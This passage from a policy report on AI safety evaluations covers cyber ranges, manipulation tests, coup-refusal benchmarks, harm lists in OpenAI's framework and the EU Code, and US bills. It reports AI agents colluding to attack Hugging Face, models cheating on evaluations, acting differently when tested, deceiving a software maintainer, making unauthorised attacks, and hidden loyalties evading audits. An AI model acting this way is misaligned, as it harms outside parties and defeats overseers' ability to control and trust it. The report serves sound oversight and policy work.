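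These tests all involve conversations about policies, purchases or beliefs, so they provide little evidence about an emergency, such as a forged order that convinces army units to stand down for one night. Persuasion that fades over ten months would still be dangerous there, because the plotters would need the deception to last only a few hours. An evaluator could run an exercise in which real officials receive a mixture of genuine and forged messages, and measure how many forgeries they act on before checking. This would be closer to the threat than a survey about policy, but the result would depend as much on the officials' procedures as on the model.

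### Cyberattack

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that evaluators let a model attack. Experts build AISI's ranges as a series of connected steps, starting after the attacker first gains access. The model must work out and complete the steps without human help, so a range tests planning and persistence as well as technical knowledge.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines and has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system like those that run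 machinery in factories and power plants. By May, Mythos Preview had completed both ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

After Mythos Preview's first success, AISI said the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported.

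On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had cracked its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The five hours reported in many headlines was its fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

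The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, its true success rate on this range could be as low as 78%. An attacker who can try again for $168 would have little need for a higher rate.

The test conditions matter more than the small number of runs. AISI switched off the safeguards that the public versions have, which is appropriate for a capability test. A setup error started the models further inside the network than intended, though still without login details. AISI had also turned off one security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of the test will correct the starting position and test models from both outside and inside the network.

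Help Net Security notes that the models could also have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models had done original security research that AISI had not seen in earlier tests.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

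The December result is relevant to OpenAI's earlier judgement that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies against well-protected targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower level, High. In August 2026, it had said only that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

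Outside testers have since found support for both conditions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reported that Astra had discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. That is evidence for the first condition, but the condition refers to "many" critical systems, and Irregular examined a limited set of targets. Zero Energy fits the second condition more closely, because AISI gave the models an objective but no method. AISI's researchers said their findings supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

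A Critical rating describes what the model could do without safeguards. The public version has several, which reduce the danger but don't remove it. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still gets through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made eight attempts would have a roughly even chance of at least one success. However, a real attack would need many successful answers, and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky.

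These safeguards also protect only one company's models. AISI found in July that two leading open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The latest jump in capability may take longer to copy. If it doesn't, a regulator who learns that a closed model has broken through a difficult simulated network may have less than a year before anyone can run a similar model without safeguards.

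### Why a range differs from a state

The biggest difference between Zero Energy and a real government network is that Zero Energy had no staff to notice an intruder, cut off part of the network or lock an account. It had automatic protection software, but a model could set off alarms without consequence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on digital security, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

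A state also has thousands of networks under separate control. Taking over one ministry's computers doesn't give an attacker control of the army's, and officials can still use telephones and paper. In some ways, though, government networks may be easier to attack than the range. They often include old systems that nobody can update properly, and the NCSC warned that the simulated company may have been more secure than many real organisations.

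An AI-assisted attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026 gives some sense of how far such attacks still are from bringing down a government. On the fifth day, millions of benefit claimants still couldn't use many of the department's online services, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* reported, and the government had not said who was responsible. The attack seriously harmed people who depend on those payments, but ministers, courts and the armed forces carried on, and nobody tried to take the government's place. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission, both of which also survived.

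To measure how close a model is to disabling a government, evaluators would need a cyber range that simulates several connected institutions, and a team of defenders working in shifts. They could record how many essential services the model shut down and how long the defenders took to restore them. A test that ends when the model gains administrator access can't distinguish a two-hour outage from a two-month one.

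### Loss of control

Tests of autonomy examine what an AI system could do without supervision and what it does when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

Evaluators often measure the longest task a system can complete without help, judged by how long it would take a skilled person. AISI found that for hacking tasks this length had been doubling every few months. Other tests more directly measure the skills an escaping system would need. AISI's RepliBench tests the skills a system needs to copy itself to other computers and keep running, and its SandboxEscapeBench tests whether a system can get out of the sealed environment it is meant to work in. These tests measure capability, so a good score doesn't mean that the system would try to escape.

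To test whether a system would break rules, evaluators put it in a realistic situation where doing so would help, and see what it does. They might give it a research task it could sabotage, or an objective it could reach faster by attacking a computer it is not allowed to access. A capable system may notice that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it would outside the test. AISI placed one agent in a sealed environment, and despite precautions it worked out which organisation was running it and who its human operator was.

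AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can inflate a model's score, but it is also evidence about loss of control, because a model that breaks the rules to pass a test is pursuing the result in a way its developer did not want.

Until recently, almost all the evidence came from laboratories. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, by December 2025 AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only under tightly controlled conditions, and none of the models it tested had spontaneously done anything harmful.

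That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a contained test of their hacking skills. In an independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. OpenAI said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved.

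The incident is stronger evidence than any simulation in one respect, because the target was a real company that had not agreed to take part. It shows that hundreds of agents can cooperate on something their developer never authorised, and that a developer can be slow to notice. The attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

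The break-in was still far from a takeover. The agents were looking for information about a test, and nothing suggests they were trying to hold on to power or prevent people from shutting them down. Once OpenAI identified them, it moved to contain them. Full loss of control means nobody can stop or reverse what a system is doing. People could stop these agents, though they couldn't undo the break-in.

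The agents also didn't all act together. The argument about automated armies depends on copies of a model usually making the same decision, but roughly 500 of the 1,200 agents stayed out of the attack. Some may never have come across the plan, so this isn't evidence that they would have refused. A test could distinguish refusal from not knowing about the plan by showing it to every agent.

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* describes an incident at AISI itself, during routine testing in which agents had access to the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI advised caution in interpreting the incident because its test design had encouraged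 the behaviour. Even so, the attempt to deceive a stranger is closer than breaking into a computer to the Chilean comparison, in which an AI system directs people remotely.

Developers and outside testers can also disagree about whether a new model is safer. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for a version of Astra with its cyber filters off and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

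Both claims could be true, because a model can behave better across a broad set of tests and worse in one kind of situation. Astra is also much better at hacking, so it may complete attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol would have started and failed to finish. The reason Astra completes these attacks matters a great deal to a developer trying to fix the problem, but it matters less to a regulator than the rate, because a model that completes a forbidden attack in more than a quarter of runs is dangerous whether the cause is bad behavior or just competence.

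### Seizure of power by people

No accepted test exists for the risk that people will use AI to stage a coup. Researchers have tested whether models refuse to help and whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty in a model.

The political scientist Andrew Hall built one of the first refusal tests in March 2026. *The Dictatorship Eval* gave five models 138 requests drawn from historical methods of authoritarian rule, such as building a system to identify protest organisers or designing a court reform that would end judicial independence. Hall made some requests directly and disguised others to varying degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

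The differences almost disappeared when the request was for routine technical work on a system whose contents made its authoritarian purpose plain. All five models then helped nearly every time. This is probably closer to how a government would use AI, since an official building a surveillance system would ask an assistant to fix a fault and would have no reason to announce a plan for tyranny. Other AI models graded the replies, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judgements, so small differences between models mean little. Grading error is less likely to explain the sharp drop in resistance across all five.

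A larger test, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), covers power in a much broader sense. It put 576 requests, divided into three equal groups, to 24 models from American and Chinese developers. In the first group, the user wants to gain power without taking it from anyone. In the second, the user wants to take power away from someone else without gaining any. In the third, called power grabs, the user wants to take someone else's power for themselves. On average, models refused 3.1% of the first group, 14.5% of the second and 23.6% of the third. They refused 13.8% of power grabs against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society.

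The requests behind the 59% figure name no method, and their domains include wealth, status and public attention as well as physical control, so the figure does not measure how often models help with coups. An assistant should often help someone who wants to replace their boss, even though that person is trying to take power from someone else. The results do show that models respond to the scale of what is at stake, as a useful safeguard would need to.

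The scores may also measure general caution more than an understanding of power. Models that often refused to help with power grabs also tended to refuse the other requests, including a control group unrelated to power. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by making it refuse more requests of every kind. A fair test would match each request for help with a coup to a similar but legitimate one, such as arranging security for legislators instead of arresting them, and count refusing the legitimate request as a failure.

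*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapted Hall's test into 96 requests in eight categories, including military coups, and examined whether models that refuse authoritarian requests also refuse ordinary political criticism. Each category has only 12 requests, so a model could refuse every request about coups and still have a true failure rate of up to 22%. A regulator would need far more requests before relying on the result.

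PowerBench also tested whether the user's identity matters. Models were somewhat more likely to help people take power from the United States than to help American users take it from others. This was true of models from both countries. The differences were small, but they suggest that a standard should vary the nationality in each request, so that a model can't pass by protecting only one government.

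Refusal tests examine the model that the public uses, but the most dangerous plotters in the argument about AI-enabled coups are insiders, who can retrain a model or use a version that refuses nothing. Hall acknowledges this limitation.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to one politician in several small models. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing which politician was involved could not detect the loyalty, while checks of the training data did much better. The models were far smaller than frontier models, so the result may not carry over exactly. But a standard that relied on conversations alone, as most tests before release do, could easily miss a loyalty that someone had carefully hidden.

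An auditor needs the developer's cooperation to check training data, but the people most able to plant a hidden loyalty in the model may also control what the auditor sees. A standard could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep a tamper-evident record of the data and of everyone who changed the model, which auditors could check much as they check a bank's records.

Exclusive access needs a similar audit. To find out whether a few people could secretly use a company's best model, an inspector would check who has permission to run it, how much computing power each person can use alone, and whether someone outside their control reads the logs. A model could fail this audit even if it behaved perfectly, because the result doesn't depend on how the model answers questions.

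### What a threshold could look like

A regulator could start by setting a separate trigger for each route. The examples below are illustrations, and no government has adopted them.

| Route | A result that could trigger safeguards or restricted access |
|---|---|
| Mass manipulation | The model agrees to deceive voters, and changes more minds by doing so than expert human campaigners do |
| Disabling cyberattack | The model shuts down an essential service on a realistic range for more than a day while a skilled team defends it |
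| AI takeover | The model makes any unauthorised attack on an outside system in 300 realistic runs |
| AI-enabled coup | The model helps with clear requests to seize power, or auditors with access to the training data can't rule out a hidden loyalty |

The trigger for AI takeover uses the rule of three, by which 300 runs without an attack would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. Based on the reported figures, GPT-6 Astra would fail this test within the first few runs. Its performance on the cyberattack trigger is still unknown because Zero Energy had no defenders.

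The four results shouldn't be combined into one score for the danger to governments, because they measure different things. An opinion shift in points, a number of completed attacks and a refusal rate have no common unit. Even if each were converted to a scale from 0 to 100, an average could hide a high score on one route. Suppose one model scores 40 on all four routes, and another scores 100 on cyberattack and 20 on each of the others. Both average 40, but the first might be too weak to succeed by any route, while the second could shut down a ministry. China's test for subversion has the same fault, since a model can fail every question on one risk and still pass overall.

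Adding the scores can also understate the danger when a plot combines routes. A plot might need both to disable the army's communications and to convince several commanders that their orders are genuine. If the two steps are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, the plot has a 1% chance. A model that raises each step's chance to 40% raises the plot's to 16%, making it 16 times as likely to succeed, though tests of either skill alone would show only a fourfold improvement.

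Refusal rates matter more when other tests show that a model is highly capable. A weak model that agrees to help with a coup is little use to the plotters, but a model that can take over military networks needs to refuse very reliably. A regulator could therefore set stricter refusal requirements for more capable models, and fail any highly capable model that has a hidden loyalty, whatever its other scores.

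Scenarios may be a better way to define tiers for this category than a total, as Caputo and colleagues suggested for risks that are hard to quantify. The top tier could be an exercise in which a team uses the model to take control of a simulated government with its own army, courts and broadcasters, against people playing the officials. Lower tiers could be parts of that scenario, such as silencing the broadcaster for a day. The exercise would test combinations of skills that tests of individual skills miss, but it would be expensive, and its result would depend on how well people played their parts.

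The convincing case that Tegmark wants from companies resembles what AISI calls a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and it doesn't need a single score. For a small companion chatbot, the company could argue that the chatbot lacks the ability to cause the harm, and a few inexpensive tests would support that. OpenAI could no longer make that argument about GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills. It would have to argue that its safeguards would hold, that defenders would recover in time, and that its own staff couldn't misuse the model. The existing tests don't provide good evidence for any of these claims.

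## Which harms belong on the list

Evaluators have good tests for some of these harms and hardly any for others, so anyone writing a pre-release safety standard has to decide whether a harm needs a good test to be listed. They also have to decide how severe or new the harm must be. OpenAI and the European Union have published their criteria. Both lists include biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they differ on political manipulation.

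### OpenAI's five criteria

Before releasing a frontier model, OpenAI tests it in a few areas that it calls tracked categories. Under its Preparedness Framework, an area belongs on this list if the risk is:

- Plausible, meaning that someone can trace a path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
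- New, meaning that the tools of 2021 could not bring about the same outcome at the same scale, for the same cost or in the same hands.
- Sudden or irreversible, meaning that people feel the harm immediately or that no feasible measure could remedy it.

A risk has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. The severity threshold is far higher than those in the state laws on catastrophic risk, since even 2,000 deaths would be 40 times SB 53's figure of 50. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

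Three areas currently meet all of OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI also lists research categories, which don't meet all the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. These include nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and models that deliberately do badly in tests. OpenAI commits to studying these risks and developing better ways to measure them.

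These criteria date from April 2025 and still appear to be the latest OpenAI has published. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 as its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical under the existing version.

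### The EU's four named risks

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models either reach so many people or could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products companies build on these models.

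The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, names four risks that developers following the Code must always assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the "strategic distortion" of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

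Developers must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists many examples to consider, including risks to public mental health, privacy, democratic processes and the environment, and risks from concentration of power. Developers then weigh features such as how quickly the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse. OpenAI requires a risk to be sudden or irreversible, while under the Code each of these features is one consideration among several. According to CSET, the Georgetown research centre, a developer has to keep adding safeguards until every risk it has identified is at an acceptable level.

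The Code allows a risk onto the list before it can be measured, but requires measurement afterwards. For each of the four named risks, a developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. A developer therefore can't skip assessing manipulation on the grounds that no good measure exists.

### Seven harms under both sets of criteria

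The table applies OpenAI's criteria to seven harms and shows how the EU Code treats each one. "Plausible" means someone can explain how AI would lead to the harm, and "severe" means the harm could reach OpenAI's figures. The judgements are not OpenAI's.

| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | New | Sudden or irreversible | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm by minors | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Related example only |
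| Biological weapons | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named |
| Loss of control | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named |
| Political manipulation | Yes | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Named |
| Seizure of power with AI | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Related example only |
| Laboratory accidents | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Named |

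The entries for self-harm by minors are the most doubtful. Tests can catch a harmful reply but not an attachment that grows over months. The known deaths are far below OpenAI's figure for severe harm, but its definition doesn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, so deaths in separate conversations could add up. If a million people at risk of suicide talked to a chatbot in a year and one in 500 died because of its replies, that would be 2,000 deaths, though many would be adults. Nobody knows the true rate, and chatbots may also prevent some suicides.

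People and websites encouraged suicide long before 2021. The only new element is that an AI companion is now available all night at almost no cost. Deaths are irreversible, but a company that notices the first few can fix its chatbot before thousands more people die. Under the EU Code, a developer would consider public mental health but could conclude that self-harm is not a systemic risk, because a small, cheap model can encourage suicide as effectively as a frontier model can.

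The only doubt about including biological weapons is whether tests can measure the danger. Models scored high on virology questions but did not give novices a clear advantage in the laboratory, so it isn't obvious that the existing tests "closely track" the danger. OpenAI still treats the area as measurable.

Whether loss of control is plausible depends on how capable AI will become and how much freedom people will give it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted together without permission, but they weren't trying to escape human control for good. The risk is also hard to measure because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI divides this harm between its two lists. It tracks self-improvement, but lists self-replication as a research category. It made that choice more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, because it thought the explanations of how self-replication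 would cause severe harm weren't mature enough.

Researchers can measure how far a conversation with an AI shifts someone's opinion, but not whether such conversations would change who governs. Propaganda existed long before AI, but AI could make it affordable to hold personal conversations with half an electorate. Most of the shift in opinion fades within months, but an election result lasts for years, and a winner who takes control of the courts could make that result permanent.

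The plausibility of AI-enabled coups is disputed because the argument assumes that governments will hand over weapons and offices to AI. A coup followed by civil war would easily meet OpenAI's severity thresholds, but a bloodless one might not. Developers can't measure the risk, because refusal tests on the public version of a model don't show what insiders could do with a version they have retrained. The EU Code lists concentration of power as an example, so a developer has to consider this harm but may decide that it isn't systemic.

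Evaluators could test whether a model warns a hobbyist about an unsafe experiment, but they don't know how much AI changes the number of laboratory accidents. Such accidents also happened long before 2021, and AI would mainly make them more frequent. They still belong on the list under the EU Code, whose first category covers accidents as well as attacks.

Legislators who used OpenAI's criteria to extend a children's standard might have to remove the harm it originally covered. The criteria suit a company deciding which capabilities need its most expensive safeguards, but they are less suitable for a public standard, which also has to deal with products that are already hurting people.

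### The dispute over manipulation

OpenAI included persuasion as a tracked category in the first version of its framework but removed it in April 2025, mainly because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. It did not claim that persuasion was impossible to measure. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that develops technical standards for recording where media came from. It said it would address persuasion through its rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

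Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the new version of the framework for its clearer categories and its attention to self-replication, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) explained that as AI becomes part of everyday life, the company needs to know that nobody can use it to manipulate people harmfully, but it still called the category "exploratory". Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, groups manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks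 as a form of misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

OpenAI's main reason follows from its definition, which, like SB 53's, leaves out the damage from a stolen election that kills nobody. OpenAI could keep its figures and add the unlawful loss of constitutional government as another kind of severe harm. Manipulation would then qualify only where it could plausibly lead to that result. This is narrower than "damage to democracy", which one could argue is too vague for a company to apply.

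The argument about solutions for society is right that voters need reliable news and election officials need ways to correct false information quickly, whatever any model can do. But provenance records are most useful for images and video, while the strongest experimental evidence of AI persuasion comes from live text conversations. A ban on political campaigning also works only if OpenAI notices violations. Testing how persuasive a model is would show how much it matters whether OpenAI catches them.

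Google DeepMind's choice has problems too. Its definition doesn't specify what counts as a substantial change or which contexts involve high stakes, and the word "exploratory" suggests that the company isn't yet confident in its threshold. The category could also include honest persuasion, as could the EU's definition, which lists persuasion alongside deception. Both would be safer if they covered only deception. The EU's wording usefully covers a few important decision-makers as well as whole populations, so it would include a forged order to an army commander.

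In practice the two companies are closer than their lists suggest. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its work on the most serious risks, but the new document includes harmful manipulation and loss of control among its headings. A risk that OpenAI had left off its own list returned in a document written with the law in mind, which suggests that an outside list can keep a subject under consideration after a company loses interest in it. The risk's inclusion in the document doesn't show that the tests for it are as demanding as those for weapons.

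### A short list or a long one

A short list lets regulators concentrate on tests that work. The EU Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 working days for most systemic risks. At that rate, one team would need 80 working days to test for four harms and 500, or about two years, to test for the 25 risks in the KORA benchmark for children. Several teams could work at once, and automated tests of children's chatbots are much faster, but qualified evaluators for the most serious risks are hard to find. Probably for this reason, the Code lets a developer go ahead without an outside evaluator if it searches properly and finds no suitable one.

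A longer list also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, and these errors are independent, a safe model has a 19% chance of failing at least one of four tests and a 72% chance of failing at least one of 25. A regulator could demand stronger evidence before failing a model on any one test, but it would then miss more of the dangerous models. Combining the scores, as China does, would hide failures on single risks.

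Short lists are also harder to abuse. Ball worried that a regulator would end up blocking models that threaten jobs, and China's list shows how a safety test can include political opinions. Some of the EU Code's examples are almost as broad as a threat to jobs, including risks to economic security and risks from "false content". An official could stretch these to cover a model that competes with a local industry or repeats an inconvenient rumour. Developers compile this part of the list themselves, which limits officials' power to add to it but also lets developers leave out inconvenient risks.

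The best argument for a long list is that harms already happening deserve at least as much attention as harms that might happen. Testing only for weapons and cyberattacks would not have helped the teenagers whose families sued. A short list based on casualties would also leave out a bloodless coup. Any fixed list can also go out of date. Within 18 months of publishing its tracked list, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons and persuasion off it and gave self-improvement a separate category. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set up a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns", which is similar to the open-ended search for side effects that Tegmark admires in drug regulation.

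The EU Code combines the two approaches by naming four risks that every developer must assess and requiring a wider search for others. Developers must take their incident reports into account when they next decide which risks to assess. If a developer finds that its model was directly or indirectly involved in someone's death, it must tell the authorities within 10 days. For serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, it has 15 days. There is no minimum number of victims, so the suicide of one teenager could count, even though self-harm isn't one of the four named risks.

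The EU's AI Office is also considering how data on everyday use of models could complement tests before release. It discussed this at a meeting with companies in July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such data could reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, but only after some people had suffered them.

A different approach would limit how capable models can become instead of listing harms. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called on leading developers to agree on a series of thresholds for general capability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Progress could be measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (РБК-Україна, *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, 2026). To cross the first threshold, a developer would have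 to show that it can monitor its systems' behaviour well enough.

General capability thresholds are better for deciding which models need the most testing than for deciding what to test them for. A threshold could catch dangers that no list anticipates, and a company couldn't avoid it by arguing about categories. But a perplexity score doesn't measure whether a model helps terrorists or deceives voters, so evaluators would still need specific tests to judge the safeguards. A threshold would also miss companion chatbots, which can harm children without being especially capable.

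### Harms that nobody can measure yet

There is a good case for leaving a harm off the list if nobody can measure it. Without a measure, a developer can't know whether it has complied, and a regulator could fail any model it disliked. A bad test can be worse than no test if the public takes a pass as proof of safety. For example, a developer could check that its model refuses a few hundred harmful requests, then claim that the model can't help anyone seize power.

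The evidence is mixed for the usual reply, that leaving a harm off the list removes the reason to develop a way to measure it. Google DeepMind published its experiments on manipulation after adding the category, but it had already researched the subject when it wrote the definition, so the category may have followed the research rather than caused it. Researchers at universities and the UK's AISI ran some of the largest persuasion experiments though no rule required them to, and Hall built his test for authoritarian requests on his own initiative.

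The reply is more convincing for risks that outsiders can't study. Anyone with access to a public chatbot can test whether it refuses a request, but only the developer can let someone inspect the training data for a hidden loyalty or check which employees can use an unreleased model. Few developers will pay for that work if no customer or regulator asks for it. Leaving these risks off the list could mean that nobody ever develops good tests for them.

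The claim that nobody can measure a harm can also mean that nobody has tried hard enough, or that the people who could measure it don't work at AI companies. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research categories partly because the relevant knowledge is classified, so a company can't fully study the risk by itself. That is a poor reason to ignore nuclear weapons, and OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and expects to work with American officials. The EU Code allows developers to use proxy tests, which stand in for tasks involving secret material. A government laboratory could test the real tasks and tell the developer only whether the model passed.

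A standard could therefore list a harm before anyone can set a pass mark for it. The developer would have to investigate the harm, publish what it safely could, and give outside researchers the access they need, but a poor result would not by itself block release. OpenAI's research categories are similar, except that the company chooses them itself and sets no deadline for developing a test, which a law could do. The experts who chaired the drafting of this part of the EU Code recommended regular updates, for example every two years, in a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. At each review, the regulator could decide whether a test had become good enough to support a threshold. If there was still no such test after several reviews, the regulator would have to explain why the harm should stay on the list.

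Political manipulation could start in this group. Experiments already measure deceptive tactics and changes in opinion, but no one has shown what score would indicate a risk to an election. Cyberattacks and biological weapons should have thresholds now. The measurements for biological weapons are poor, but a mistake could kill so many people that waiting for a precise test would be reckless.

### One standard or several

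A single standard for all these harms would have some advantages. Parents and legislators would have one regulator to hold responsible, and a developer couldn't avoid a test by reclassifying a risky feature. The regulator could also examine a company's biology filters more closely if its chatbot kept encouraging suicide.

But some tests apply to models and others to finished products. The EU Code covers models, not the finished systems companies build from them, although developers must consider how those systems could change a model's risks. The chairs expected the rules on systemic risk to apply to only about five to 15 companies. California's rules for companion chatbots apply to the operators of finished products. A single standard could require a small company that runs a homework chatbot to hire virologists, or a developer that sells only to research laboratories to test for bad advice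 about eating disorders.

It would also repeat a lot of work. If companies build 500 products on one frontier model and a biological evaluation takes 20 working days, testing the model once would take 20 days, while testing every product would take 10,000. Almost all of that extra time would be wasted if the products used the same model with at least the same safeguards. For self-harm, however, a result for the underlying model is weak evidence of how 500 companion characters with different instructions will behave, so companies need to test each product, and test it again when they change the character.

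Tests for biological weapons risks also need more secrecy than tests for child safety. A regulator that ran both under one set of rules would probably have to hide too much of the child safety testing from parents or reveal too much of the biological testing.

Separate standards are therefore better, as long as the tests under each use the other's results. The model standard would cover weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and other dangers that depend mainly on what the model can do. The product standard would cover self-harm and other risks that depend on how a company presents the model to its users. Manipulation belongs in both, because the developer determines how persuasive a model can be and the operator decides whether it poses as a voter's neighbour.

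The largest gap between model tests and product tests would be products that change the model. A small company might download an open model, retrain it as a companion for teenagers, and accidentally weaken its refusals to help with dangerous biology. The original model would have passed its tests, and the children's test wouldn't include biology, so nobody would check whether the retrained model still refuses. The EU Code already lets a developer skip some tests for a model that is no more capable than one it has assessed, provided that no other known difference makes it more dangerous. If a product standard used the same rule, a company could rely on the original model's results if it left the model and its safeguards intact, but would have to repeat the relevant tests if it retrained the model or removed a filter.

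## Who runs the tests and what follows when a model fails

The most detailed federal proposals of 2026, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic, would both leave the testing to private evaluators and let the government halt a dangerous model. Neither would make every developer wait for approval before releasing a model.

### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with other members of both parties on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

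In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of a Reuters report. Reuters couldn't find out what would count as reasonable. The draft would also override some state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators would introduce anything before the November elections.

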